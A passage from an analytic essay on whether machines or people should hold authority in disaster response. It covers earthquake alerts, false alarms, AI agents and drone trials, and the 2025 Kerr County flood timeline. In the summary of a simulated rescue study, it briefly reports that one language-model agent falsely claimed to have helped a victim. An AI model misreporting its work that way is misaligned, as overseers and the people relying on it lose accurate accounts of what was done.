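A computer that has to issue a warning within seconds has little data to go on. Each second it waits improves its estimate but shortens the warning by a second. Stogaitis explains that Android therefore estimates more than once. The first estimate gives the earliest warning, and later ones can widen the area warned. Google's *Android Earthquake Alerts System*, a set of slides for California officials, describes how a later estimate can upgrade an alert. A phone that has received the quieter "Be Aware" notice gets the loud "Take Action" alert if the estimated magnitude rises and strong enough shaking is now likely at its location.

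ShakeAlert's first estimates can be wrong too. On the morning of 24 June 2026, an earthquake struck Mendocino County in northern California. *Bay Area Wakes Up to Yet Another Earthquake Alert* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the first alert gave its magnitude as 6.0. Seismologists soon put it at 5.6. More than a million people received an alert, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). Many of them, in cities as far away as Oakland, hardly felt anything. The system was mostly working as designed. Its minimum threshold is weak shaking, so the alert went to people who could expect to feel very little (ABC7 San Francisco, *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake*, 2026).

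ShakeAlert made one much worse mistake on 4 December 2025, when it issued a warning for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People around San Francisco Bay, about 180 miles away, received phone alerts with instructions to drop, cover and hold on. A USGS geophysicist told Reuters that he knew of no earlier false alert like it, although the system had exaggerated the size or depth of real earthquakes.

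USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives the preliminary explanation. The system had readings from five seismometers. Three were false because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth came from a faulty instrument, and the fifth picked up local noise in a city. The software has safeguards against signals like these, but they didn't stop the alert. Requiring several stations to agree is a sensible check only if they are unlikely to fail together, and here a single fault affected three of them.

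Similarly, in Japan in August 2013, noise from a seabed seismometer helped trigger a warning of a magnitude 7.8 earthquake when the actual earthquake was tiny. Trains stopped across a large part of the country.

Nobody could have checked the Nevada alert before it went out without making the system useless in a real earthquake. Staff could only correct it afterwards, and the USGS took the false report off its website within moments. Six days later, members of Congress from California wrote to the agency's director to ask about the error and the general criteria for sending alerts (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). The agency published its preliminary account in January. Although a machine sent the alert, officials had to explain the rule and the fault, which is roughly the kind of accountability that defenders of automated authority promise. The mistake didn't deter governments from using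 the system, either. By September 2026 the USGS was working with seismologists in Nevada on a plan to extend ShakeAlert there, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026).

### When it pays to act before you are sure

The barrier and the earthquake alerts both act before anyone can be certain of the danger. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a needless action would do compared with a delay.

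In an invented example, a county thinks there's a 0.4 chance that a flood will reach a riverside district. Acting now will avert a loss of 100 if the flood comes. If the county waits an hour, it will know for certain whether the flood is coming, but acting then would avert a loss of only 50. The action costs C whether or not the flood comes.

If the county acts now, it always pays C, and four times in ten it saves 100. On average, acting now is worth 0.4 × 100 − C, or 40 − C. If it waits, it pays C only when the flood is coming, and then it saves 50. Waiting is worth 0.4 × (50 − C) on average.

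| Cost of acting (C) | Value of acting now | Value of waiting an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 16 |
| 40 | 0 | 4 |

An action that costs 10, such as closing a road, is worth taking at once. For an action that costs 40, such as emptying a hospital, the county does better to wait for more information. Acting at once and waiting are equally good when the cost, C, is about 33.

The same sum works for other numbers. Call the chance of disaster *p*, the loss averted by acting now *A*, and the loss averted by acting later *B*. As long as acting later would still be worth its cost, the county should act now if

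*p*(*A* − *B*) > (1 − *p*)*C*

The left side is what the county can expect to lose by delaying, and the right side is what it can expect to waste by acting when no flood comes. In the example, where *A* − *B* is 50, an action costing 10 is worth taking immediately if the chance of a flood is above about 17%. For an action costing 40, the threshold is about 44%.

With an earthquake, *B* is zero, because telling people to take cover after the shaking has passed doesn't help them. Waiting is then worth nothing, and the system should send the alert whenever *pA* is greater than *C*. Since *C* is a few seconds under a table, even a fairly small chance of strong shaking is enough to justify an alert.

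Automation is therefore easier to justify when an action does little harm, or when it can be reversed, because reversing it undoes some of the harm. A train can start again and a road can reopen, but a frail patient may not survive a needless move at night. The harm should be judged against the loss at stake. Closing the Maeslant barrier stopped ships for more than ten hours, a considerable disruption but a small one compared with a flood in Rotterdam.

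The calculation shows when to act early, but not that a machine should be the one to act. A duty officer who can decide in two minutes can close the road almost as soon as a computer could, and she might also check the gauge. An automatic rule has a large advantage only if finding and persuading someone would take most of the hour. But the example assumes that waiting an hour would resolve the officials' uncertainty. If it wouldn't, waiting is worth less than the table shows.

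### The cost of a false alarm

Opponents of automatic alerts can object that the calculation understates the harm of a false phone alert, because people who receive one may ignore the next warning.

Suppose that, in the example, each false alarm does extra damage of F by weakening people's response to later warnings. There is a 0.6 chance that no flood comes, so if the county acts now, at a cost of 10, the action is worth 30 − 0.6F, while waiting is still worth 16. Acting now remains better as long as F is below about 23, more than twice the cost of the action, so the objection succeeds only if the damage to trust from each false alarm is greater than that.

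Mistaken evacuation alerts gave many people in Los Angeles good reason to lose trust in emergency warnings in January 2025. Several large fires were already burning when the Kenneth Fire broke out on 9 January at the western edge of the San Fernando Valley. The county meant to warn people near the fire to get ready to leave, but the warning went to phones across the whole county, which has nearly ten million residents, and it didn't include the fire's location. A correction followed about 20 minutes later, but some phones kept receiving mistaken alerts into the next day. The county's director of emergency management had to ask people not to turn off alerts on their phones.

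LA County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* lists a congressional report on the Kenneth Fire alerts, published by Representative Robert Garcia's office in May 2025. The report traced the mistake mainly to the alerting software. County staff had marked the right area on the map, but the software apparently failed to pass it on to the federal system that sends alerts to phones, probably because of a network fault. Staff got no warning that anything was missing. The report also criticised the alert's vague wording. If the message had named the fire, most recipients could have worked out that it wasn't meant for them.

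County staff decided to send the Kenneth Fire alert, wrote it and chose the area, although the alert is sometimes used as an argument for keeping a person in charge. Their decision was reasonable. Asking someone to approve the alert would not have helped unless the software had shown them where it was really going. Both this mistake and the Nevada one came from faults in communications and from software that didn't detect them. Whether a person or a rule sends the alert, an agency needs to reduce such faults by testing the equipment and adding a check that blocks any message with no area attached.

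The damage a false alarm does to later warnings is harder to estimate. Much of the research is about tornadoes in the United States, where roughly three warnings in four have been false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared the records of different areas and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. They estimated that a typical increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual share of false alarms didn't predict whether people took shelter.

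Lim and colleagues relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, the outcome that ultimately matters, but areas with many false alarms could differ from others in ways their statistics missed. Their result is a good reason for an agency to keep count of its false alarms and not assume they are harmless.

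People may be more forgiving of earthquake alerts. More than 1.5 million people answered a survey attached to Android's alerts, and Stogaitis reports that 79% of those who received an alert but felt no earthquake still found it very helpful. Google ran the survey, though, and people who found the alerts annoying may have turned them off or not bothered to answer. The survey also asked what people thought of one alert, not what they did when the next one came. Someone who has had one false alarm in ten years may react differently from someone who gets several a year.

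On this evidence, false alarms are a reason to choose thresholds carefully, but they don't defeat the case for automating alerts. An agency that sends alerts for weak shaking will bother many people who feel nothing, as in Mendocino, and one that waits for strong shaking will sometimes warn people too late. Officials can choose between those errors before an earthquake and change the threshold when complaints or missed warnings build up. They would face the same choice if a duty officer sent every alert, but her threshold would be unwritten, so nobody could inspect it.

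### Narrow rules written by people

BOS closes the barrier without an operator, so engineers describe it as autonomous, but it doesn't judge for itself what the situation calls for. People chose the water levels, wrote down the order of the steps and decided what should happen if the port didn't reply. Fixed rules like these still need someone who remembers the reasons for them. Goorden and colleagues needed 95 requirements to model part of the rules, and they had to ask experts on the system why some of them existed. The programmers wrote the system's mathematical specifications about 30 years ago, and Rijkswaterstaat now has trouble finding companies with people who fully understand them.

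Very little of this is modern AI. BOS dates from the 1990s. ShakeAlert and Android's system use complicated calculations to estimate an earthquake's size, but fixed thresholds determine who gets which alert. Fixed rules also send the National Weather Service's most serious flash-flood warnings to phones automatically once a forecaster issues them, as happened in Texas in July 2025. A better forecasting model could make any of these rules more accurate without giving the machine more discretion.

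These systems can follow fixed rules because instruments can measure what triggers them, such as water height or the strength of shaking, and because the right response is nearly always the same. Their success is good evidence for automating a flood siren, a train brake or the first alert to a town. It is much weaker evidence for automating an evacuation, where the right instructions depend on which roads are open, who can't walk and which shelters have room.

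## The case for AI that judges and acts for itself

People who favour autonomous action argue that a capable machine should use its own judgement where a fixed rule works badly, as in an evacuation, or where no person is free to decide. They can still accept that earthquake alerts and storm barriers should keep following thresholds.

Supporters of AI that judges and acts for itself argue that machines in the field lose contact with their operators, thousands of incidents can happen at once, and no rule fits every event.

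### Lost contact and long queues

Suppose a drone is searching a flooded valley, out of radio range behind a ridge. Its camera picks up a family on the roof of a house that is breaking up, and it carries one inflatable raft. If it needs its operator's permission to drop the raft, it has to fly back into range. At 10 metres a second, a 3-kilometre flight takes five minutes each way, so getting permission delays the drop by ten minutes plus the time the operator takes to answer. She would also be deciding from pictures five minutes old.

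A rule such as "drop the raft to anyone on a roof" would cover this case, but it wouldn't help the drone choose between two roofs or work out that the people on one of them already have a boat.

Better equipment can reduce how often contact is lost. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) suggests running AI on servers in mobile command units inside the disaster zone, and using satellites if the ground network fails. But a satellite link is of little use to a robot deep inside a collapsed building.

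The second reason is that having one operator for each vehicle becomes unworkable as a fleet grows, even when communication is reliable. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, which describes two projects that use language models to control groups of drones, one for rescue and firefighting and the other for guarding and inspecting sites such as power plants. Yet in their prototype, an operator previews and confirms every movement the model proposes.

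If 20 drones each needed a decision every five minutes, they would send their operator 240 requests an hour. At 30 seconds per request, she could answer 120, so after an hour another 120 would be waiting and the newest would wait a further hour. She could keep up by spending 15 seconds on each request, but she would have less time to check each one.

More operators would shorten the queue, but few counties could afford to keep dozens on call for a flood that comes once in twenty years. A county could instead run as many copies of an AI system as the available computers allow. But the copies share the same faults. If a model mistakes muddy water for a road, every copy may make that mistake on the same night, while tired operators tend to make different mistakes.

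As a middle course, Merritt and colleagues want operators to be able to set goals and limits for a whole group of drones, then step in to redirect particular ones. This would require fewer approvals, but the drones would have to make more small decisions themselves.

### Events that no rule anticipated

If an evacuation depends on 20 roads, each open or closed, there are more than a million combinations. Nobody could write a separate instruction for each, but an ordinary route-finding program can handle them all because its designers defined what a road is and what closing one means. Cases that involve something the designers left out are harder.

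Luo and Leon-Garcia's design for such cases uses AI agents, which are language models that can plan several steps and operate other software. In their example of a large disaster, separate agents sort reports by severity, allocate vehicles, assess damage from drone images and communicate with other agencies. Then a chemical leaks at a building that the system has already prioritised for medical evacuation. The system creates an agent for hazardous materials and passes that agent's findings to the agents that set priorities and allocate vehicles, so that crews with protective equipment go to the building. When the new agent can't identify the chemical, it consults an agent at a neighbouring agency.

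Even so, the design lets the AI only recommend an evacuation, which the incident commander has to approve. In the example, the system recommends clearing several city blocks, and the commander adds another. Routine actions, such as sending standard equipment, go ahead without approval. People also decide beforehand what kinds of agent the system may create and what each may do, and a conventional program checks every change against those limits.

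Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it 50 times on each of three applications, including the emergency one. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A script approved every request that would have gone to a person, and the researchers counted the agents' actions but didn't score the quality of their decisions. The runs are evidence that the software can enforce its limits, but not that the agents would handle a chemical leak well or that a busy commander would notice their mistakes.

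### The Cranfield experiment

The most striking figure in favour of machine judgement comes from Cranfield University in England, where researchers reported that an AI system was 39% more accurate than human operators. Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025), in *Structured AI decision-making in disaster management*, asked people and the system the same five kinds of question in turn:

- Is this social media post informative about a disaster?
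- What kind of humanitarian matter does it concern?
- How severe is the damage in this post?
- Does this satellite image show major damage?
- Does this drone image show a destroyed building?

The posts and images came from real disasters, including seven in 2017. But the software drew each item at random, so one scenario could combine a post and a satellite image from different disasters. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the label in the data set, and nobody had to send a crew or issue a warning, even in simulation.

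The AI's recognition models gave each possible answer a confidence score. A second program, which had learned by trial and error, used those scores to pick an answer or ask for another item. The AI was right 88% of the time, compared with 63.34% for the people. The gap is about 25 percentage points, and the 39% is the relative difference (88 / 63.34 ≈ 1.39).

The "human operators" were 61 people the researchers found through Facebook, LinkedIn and personal contacts. Thirty had volunteered in disasters, 19 were victims, and only 12 were "stakeholders", the study's term for people involved in rescue or relief operations. The stakeholders got 65% right, about the same as the victims. No participant saw the confidence scores.

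The comparison also favoured the AI because the models learned the researchers' labelling conventions from thousands of examples, while the people had only a short practice session. For example, the researchers had merged "mild damage" into "little or no damage".

Dcruz and colleagues also tested a much simpler program that always chose the answer with the highest confidence score, and it got 82% right. About three-quarters of the AI's lead over people therefore came from recognising what was in the posts and images, which a coordination aid could also do. The decision-making part added only six percentage points. In the comparison with people, the AI never asked for more data, while people did so about a tenth of the time. Choosing whether to act or wait for better information is one of the hardest parts of disaster response, and the experiment provides hardly any evidence that AI does it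 well.

### Language models as rescuers and planners

Simulated rescues come closer to testing how AI acts. Silva and Macharet (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*, put teams of language-model agents in a simulated building where victims needed water, food or medicine, some urgently. Each agent carried limited supplies, knew the whole map and every victim's needs, and messaged the others after each action.

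For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple rule under which each rescuer goes to the victim it can help most, choosing the nearest if several are equal, and skips anyone whom a closer teammate can fully help. The rule saved 34 victims. The best language model, Cogito 32B, saved 28.5 on average across two settings, and the worst saved 20. Some agents got lost or ended the mission early, and one wrongly reported that it had helped a victim.

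The models did better than the rule at reaching urgent victims quickly. But the rule used urgency only to break ties, and a programmer could change that in a few minutes.

The experiment supports fixed rules, but it suited them unusually well. The map was complete, every need was listed and nothing unexpected happened, so judgement could add little. The eight models, from the Cogito, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Small families, were also small, with 14 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They were well behind the best models even in 2025, so their scores are now a poor guide to what AI can do.

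A more recent test, *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), used stronger language models. The 14 models received descriptions of 26 software tools, including ones that assess building damage and predict flood depth, and had to plan 233 tasks of one to nine steps each. A correct plan used the right tools in the right order and passed the right results from one to the next.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 73.39% of its plans correct under the most successful of five prompting methods. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 65.67%. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, scored between 4% and 37% depending on the method. Google and OpenAI have since released newer generations of models, so the best current ones would probably score higher.

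Gemini was almost perfect on single-step tasks but got only 53% to 61% of the four-step plans right. If every step has the same independent chance of being right, a score of 57% on four steps corresponds to about 87% per step, and a nine-step plan would be right only about 29% of the time. Since Gemini rarely failed on single steps, much of the difficulty seems to lie in fitting the steps together. This is a serious weakness in an AI that acts alone, because nobody checks each step before it starts the next.

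The scoring may make the models look worse than they are. Chen and colleagues compared each plan with a single correct answer, so a different plan that would have worked got no credit. They also didn't run the plans, so a model couldn't see an error message and try again, as an agent normally would. But most of the tasks were about analysing information, and a model that plans a flood-depth calculation perfectly might still be poor at deciding whom to evacuate.

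### Drones that wait for approval

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes its language model as an "autonomous mission commander" for a swarm of drones. An operator shows the model what she wants by speaking to it or marking an image, and it divides the work among the drones and writes the code that flies them. In the full version of the system, however, the drones don't take off until she approves the plan.

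The researchers tested it in a flight simulator with three drones. One mapped obstacles, one searched for survivors with an infrared camera and the third relayed radio signals. Ten operators, from novices to experts, each tried four methods in ten random scenarios, for a total of 400 runs. A mission failed if a drone hit something, flew into a zone of strong wind or lost its radio link.

| Method | Missions that succeeded | Average time |
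|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the flight code | 87% | 1,295 seconds |
| Language model without the planning system | 11% | 393 seconds |
| Planning system, no approval | 62% | 387 seconds |
| Planning system, operator approves or corrects | 94% | 463 seconds |

Approval added 76 seconds to the average attempt and prevented most of the failures. If crews could fly a failed mission again, approval would also save time overall. The average time to a success would be the average time per attempt divided by the success rate, or 624 seconds without approval (387/0.62) and 493 seconds with it (463/0.94).

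Flying without approval would be faster only if approval added more than about 200 seconds. An operator with one mission and a working radio should be well within that limit, but one with 120 requests waiting or a drone behind a ridge would easily exceed it. The experiment is good evidence for asking an operator who is available, but it does little to weaken the argument from lost contact and long queues. It couldn't have tested lost contact, because losing the link ended the mission.

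The gap between 62% and 94% also doesn't measure how much better people's judgement was. Half of the failures in the version without approval came from wind zones that appeared at random after the first minute. Ji and colleagues give the example of an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the north-west. The version without approval carried out its first plan. If it had received the same alerts and been able to revise the plan, it might have avoided some of those failures by itself. The model was also old, a version of Qwen from 2023.

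The operators found using the full system much easier than writing code. Their average workload fell about 60%, from 71.2 to 28.3 on a 100-point scale. But few rescuers would write flight code during a search, so the comparison exaggerates both this benefit and the time saved.

Ji and colleagues, Merritt and colleagues, and Luo and Leon-Garcia all required human approval for the actions they considered most consequential, and performance may not be the only reason. Merritt and colleagues had worked with Danish and Spanish emergency services and with security staff at a power plant. These groups wanted machines that didn't need constant attention, but they also objected to ones they couldn't understand or override, so they might reject even a machine that outperformed its operators.

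### Putting out wildfires without an operator

Wildfires are among the best cases for a machine that acts alone. A drone may be able to put out a fire that has just started, but not one that has been spreading for an hour. Many fires also start in remote places with poor communications.

In June 2026, the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs technology competitions, tested the systems of its wildfire competition finalists outdoors in Nenana, near Fairbanks, Alaska. XPRIZE required the systems to detect, locate and suppress fires "without human intervention".

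The results were mixed. In September, XPRIZE (2026) awarded $4.55 million from an $11 million competition that also had a track for detecting fires from space. Nobody won the grand prize (Mouallem, *How to win an XPRIZE*, 2026). The American defence company Anduril, which entered a fleet of autonomous aircraft, received $2.2 million even though it failed to detect either of its first two test fires. Dryad Networks (2026), which makes wildfire sensors, announced in July that its system had demonstrated detection and suppression in the finals. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that machines can now do the whole job at least some of the time.

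Anduril had trouble with the first step, sensing. Taking the operator out of the decision saves no time if the aircraft hasn't found the fire.

It's also unclear how much judgement a firefighting drone needs. XPRIZE wants to end destructive wildfires while allowing beneficial ones, so a drone shouldn't put out every fire it finds. Forest managers could mark on a map where fires may burn and where drones should put them out. A drone that followed the map would be using automated authority, and would need its own judgement only for hard cases, such as a useful fire that the wind was pushing towards a village.

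### Simulated success and unscored officials

Apart from the wildfire trials, nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations and prepared data, and critics can reasonably object that success there is weak evidence of success in a real disaster. *Learning-enabled collaborative intelligence in search and rescue robotics*, a survey of the field, reports that methods which coordinate robots well in controlled settings often do worse when visibility is poor, sensors are noisy or signs of survivors are ambiguous. Liu, Chu and Feng (2026), in *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, reviewed 198 studies and listed the limited testing of decision algorithms among the field's persistent problems. Anduril's poor performance one day in Alaska shows that even a well-funded company's aircraft can fall far short outdoors.

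Supporters of autonomy can reply that hardly anyone scores human decisions either. Inquiries study failures and don't usually count how often duty officers made the right call on other nights, so critics may be comparing a machine's measured error rate with an assumed one for officials. The Cranfield experiment, for all its faults, gave the machine and people with experience of disasters the same questions, and the people got about a third of them wrong. Researchers have counted false alarms in tornado warnings, but officials who order evacuations rarely have a comparable record.

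The reply works against anyone who wants proof that a machine is safe but asks for none from the official it would replace. It doesn't show that the machine is better. More is also at stake in trusting an untested machine, because a single model could be making decisions in hundreds of counties, while an official with poor judgement usually affects only one.

An agency could collect the missing evidence by running an AI system alongside its officers for a year. The system would receive the same live reports as the officers and record what it would do, but have no power to act. The agency would record the officers' decisions too. Both the system and the officers would face the confused and incomplete information that simulations tend to leave out.

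The agency still wouldn't learn what would have happened if someone had carried out the machine's decisions. Evidence would build up fastest for decisions that crews make every week and can correct afterwards, such as where a drone should search next. For a rare and dangerous decision like evacuating a town, a year of records might contain no examples.

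## Information or authority: the Kerr County flood of 2025

Officials rarely have to evacuate a town, so most of the evidence about how they make that decision comes from investigations of single disasters. In these investigations, supporters of coordination aids tend to see people who would have acted sooner if they had known more, while supporters of automated authority see people who knew enough but had to wait for permission.

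The flood in Kerr County, Texas, before dawn on 4 July 2025 is a useful test of the two views because two alert systems covered the county that night. The National Weather Service could send warnings to phones without asking anyone in the county, while alerts from the county's own system needed a supervisor's approval. Floods across central Texas killed at least 135 people, most of them in Kerr County, including 28 at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River.

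The two systems also sent different messages to different audiences, and the people running them knew different things, so the need for approval can't explain every difference in the results.

### Two ways to reach a phone

The weather service sends Wireless Emergency Alerts, which are loud phone messages that require no app or sign-up. A forecaster writes a warning and marks the area it covers. A national system run by FEMA confirms that the sender is authorised, but FEMA doesn't approve the wording. Phone companies then send the alert to phones in that area. People can turn the alerts off, and phones without reception don't receive them.

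Kerr County used CodeRED, a commercial service that sends recorded calls and texts, mainly to people who had signed up or whose numbers were in the local phone directory. In 2021 the county connected it to FEMA's system so that its messages could also reach tourists, according to *Kerr County officials waited 90 minutes to send emergency alert after requested* (Rosenfeld, Kofsky and Romero, 2025). The county therefore had the means to alert every phone in an area.

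### The timeline

The most reliable times for the weather service's actions come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). For the county's actions, the table uses the sheriff's testimony to state legislators, reported in Click2Houston's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025), and county records obtained by The Texas Tribune. The river flows from Camp Mystic to the small community of Hunt, about five miles downstream, and then to Kerrville, the county seat, nearly ten miles farther.

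| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | Forecasters issued a flood watch, which doesn't go to phones |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | Forecasters sent a flash flood warning to phones in an area including Hunt |
| 2:52 | The manager of a riverside inn called 911 about a big flood coming |
| About 3:00 | The river reached flood stage at Hunt |
| 3:19 and 3:33 | Forecasters issued river flood warnings for Hunt and then Kerrville, neither of which went to phones |
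| 3:38 to 3:43 | Forecasters called the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office five times without getting through |
| 4:03 | Forecasters sent phones a flash flood emergency, their most serious alert |
| 4:22 | A firefighter asked for a CodeRED alert |
| 4:23 | A sergeant approved it |
| 4:40 or 5:01 | The alert went out (the records and the sheriff disagree) |
| 5:10 | The river at Hunt peaked at 37.5 feet (11.4 metres) |
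| 5:34 | Forecasters sent the first phone alert that covered Kerrville |
| About 6:00 | The river reached flood stage at Kerrville |
| 6:19 | Forecasters reached the emergency coordinator |

The first warning gave Hunt 106 minutes of lead time, well above the weather service's goal of 65. Kerrville got only 26 minutes, even though it was downstream and the water took hours to arrive.

The weather service's parent agency objected to judging a single place against the 65-minute goal, which it said was meant as an average over all warnings. It added that its forecasters had averaged 99 minutes during that week's floods. The inspector general's office replied that an average doesn't show which communities had plenty of notice and which had little. The local figure is the useful one for deciding how to warn Kerrville.

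### How long approval took

A firefighter asked a dispatcher for a message telling people in Hunt to find higher ground or stay home. She replied, "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor." Reporters obtained recordings of the exchange within days, and it became the best-known evidence that people had died while officials waited for permission. CBS News headlined its report *Some Texas flood alerts were delayed as officials waited for authorization*.

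According to the sheriff, however, the approval took a minute. The message then took 38 minutes to go out, or 17 if the county's records are right. Removing the need for approval would therefore have saved only one minute. Of the five steps of a response, sending accounted for nearly all of this delay.

Two dispatchers were on duty. Between the request and 5:01 they handled 19 calls for help and 168 radio transmissions, or one every 12 or 13 seconds. Earlier, one of them had spent 24 minutes on the phone with a caller who had two young children and water coming into the house, while also working the radio and another phone. A program that marked the area, drafted the alert and sent it as soon as the sergeant agreed could have prevented most of the delay. It would have been a coordination aid, because a person would still have decided whether to send the alert.

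The sheriff had reason to play down the wait for approval, since his office was responsible for it. Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025) reports that he had refused to say when the alert went out until legislators questioned him. But his account of the dispatchers' workload fits the recordings, and he had little to gain by admitting that an approved alert went unsent for 38 minutes.

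Early news reports gave a much longer delay, of 72 or 90 minutes. The earliest CodeRED message that KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station, could confirm reached someone in Hunt at 5:34. It alerted them to a flash flood warning for their address, and the weather service had issued one for that stretch of river in the same minute. CodeRED had also carried the 1:14 warning, according to records described in The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information* (2025). The 5:34 message was therefore probably a forwarded weather service warning, not the evacuation message the firefighter had asked for. That wouldn't explain why some residents got their first CodeRED alert after 10 a.m., as Rosenfeld and colleagues reported.

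### The officials who were asleep

The much longer wait came before anyone asked for an alert. The firefighter made the request 188 minutes after the first flash flood warning, and no local evacuation message went out in that time.

Three people could have ordered one. The county judge, the elected head of county government in Texas, was asleep at a lake house near Austin. The emergency management coordinator was ill and asleep at home, and the sheriff slept until a deputy called him at about 4:20. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) found that county officials were "substantially absent from duty" and that the coordinator had left "no delegate at the watch".

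The county had a written plan for this situation. If the judge was unavailable, the most senior commissioner was supposed to take over, and the fire marshal was next in line for the coordinator's job. The plan called for "High Readiness" after a flash flood warning, which could include warning the public and evacuating low-lying areas. Supporters of automated authority can fairly say that a rule is of little use if the only people who can carry it out are asleep, and that a computer would have received the warning at 1:14 and acted on it.

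The plan couldn't have run on a computer as written, though, because it only listed evacuation as something officials might do. Someone would have had to turn that option into a definite rule, such as sending a particular message to every riverside address whenever the weather service warned of flash flooding there.

It's also uncertain what the officials would have done if they had been awake. The coordinator told legislators that the forecasts looked much like earlier ones that hadn't led to floods, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). At 6:27, more than an hour after the river peaked at Hunt, the judge emailed him that "our drought finally broke" and asked whether it was time to declare an emergency. The judge was awake by then and had the authority to act, but he still didn't know how bad the flood was.

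### What the forecasters and dispatchers didn't know

The forecasters' calls after 3:38 are a good example for supporters of coordination aids. The forecasters wanted someone on the ground to confirm what the radar showed, but their calls to the sheriff's office disconnected at once. When a forecaster got through at 4:32, the staff said that low crossings were flooding but that they were too busy to talk.

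Dispatchers already had the confirmation that forecasters wanted. At 3:27 a fire department had reported an impassable river crossing, and at 3:30 a family stranded on a roof had called for help. No rescues appear in the weather office's logs until about 5:40. Some county officials also had no account on the chat service that forecasters use to talk to emergency managers.

If software had copied the 911 reports to the weather office as they came in, the forecasters could have declared the flash flood emergency up to half an hour earlier. Instead, they gave up waiting for confirmation and declared it at 4:03 based on radar and rain gauges alone.

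The sociologists would have recommended routing messages this way, since what the dispatchers knew wasn't reaching other organisations. But it would have helped because the forecasters were awake and could alert the public themselves. Sending the same reports to the coordinator's inbox would have achieved nothing until he woke up.

### Two rules set in advance

The 1:14 warning reached phones partly because the local weather office had decided, long before the storm, never to use the lowest of the three flash flood warning levels, which doesn't trigger phone alerts. The office made that decision because the area floods so often.

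That decision may have made a large difference. Only one to two inches of rain had fallen by 1:14, and a forecaster free to choose might reasonably have picked the lowest level. Phones might then have stayed silent until the forecasters extended the warning at 3:35 or declared the emergency at 4:03, both after the river had flooded at Hunt.

This is good evidence for delegation. The federal government had given forecasters the power to alert the public directly, and their office had settled in advance that a flash flood warning was serious enough to wake people, so no mayor or sheriff had to agree that night. The decision also fits the earlier calculation about when to act before being sure, because waking people does much less harm than letting them drown.

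Another rule delayed phone warnings in Kerrville. At 3:33, the forecasters issued a river flood warning that predicted moderate flooding in the town. But the weather service's systems aren't set up to send river flood warnings to phones, broadcasters or weather radio. If this one had gone to phones, people in Kerrville would have had 147 minutes of lead time instead of 26. The forecasters had the information and the authority to issue the warning, but a setting chosen years earlier kept it from most of the people who needed it.

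A rule based on the gauge at Hunt would have helped Kerrville about as much. The weather service receives readings every 15 minutes, with a delay of six or seven minutes, so a computer would have detected by about 3:22 that the river had reached flood stage. If it had alerted everyone along the river as far as Kerrville, the town would have had more than two and a half hours of warning. Such a rule would also send false alarms when a flood at Hunt weakened before reaching Kerrville, and a county would need to check past floods to see how often that happens.

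### A person on night duty

A person decided to issue the 1:14 warning, although rules helped carry it to phones. The lead meteorologist had looked at the forecast that evening and kept a colleague on until 2 a.m. Two lead meteorologists then ran the office until morning. They used judgement beyond the labelling rule when they declared the emergency at 4:03, because the sheriff's office wasn't answering and there were no river gauges above Hunt on the South Fork, the branch that runs past Camp Mystic.

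Kerr County might therefore have needed an awake official more than a machine. In neighbouring Kendall County, the emergency coordinator was up at midnight with what his county judge called an "uneasy feeling". He stayed in touch with the sheriff's office through the night and opened the emergency operations centre at 4 a.m. The town of Comfort had flood sirens, and KSAT reports that a firefighter could set them off by pressing a button. Everyone in Comfort survived, according to iNFOnews' *A small Texas community where everyone survived flooding has sirens*.

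Comfort had an easier task because it is downstream of Kerrville, and the flood had hit communities above it hours earlier. The comparison shows that a person on duty can be good enough when the water takes hours to arrive, but not that the same coordinator could have saved people in the camps near Hunt.

Paying someone to be on duty every night would be expensive for a rural county. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes more than four full-time staff, and Kerr County's emergency management office lists only one employee on its website. But the county could have put an officer on duty only when the weather service issued a flood watch, which it did nearly 12 hours before the first warning on 4 July. Or it could have let the dispatchers, who were already awake, send a prepared message without asking permission. They would still have needed a way to send it in seconds, because they had almost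 no time.

A machine is more dependable than a single officer in that it doesn't fall ill or go away for a holiday weekend. In Kerr County, both had happened at once. A rota with named substitutes would solve the same problem if people followed it, but the county's plan already named them.

Texas law leaves evacuation orders to local officials, and a legislator asked whether the state should be able to step in when they fail. Nim Kidd, the state's emergency management chief, advised against it. According to The Kerr County Lead's *State emergency chief details Kerr County failures, calls for overhaul* (2026), he thought local governments might stop preparing if they expected the state to rescue them. Automation could have a similar effect if a county that trusts a computer to send its alerts becomes slower to train staff or plan evacuation routes. It would still need trained staff and planned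 routes after the alert went out.

### Why an early warning didn't save more people

Many people around Hunt died even though the system that didn't need local approval gave them well over an hour and a half of warning. This suggests that slow approval didn't cause most of the deaths.

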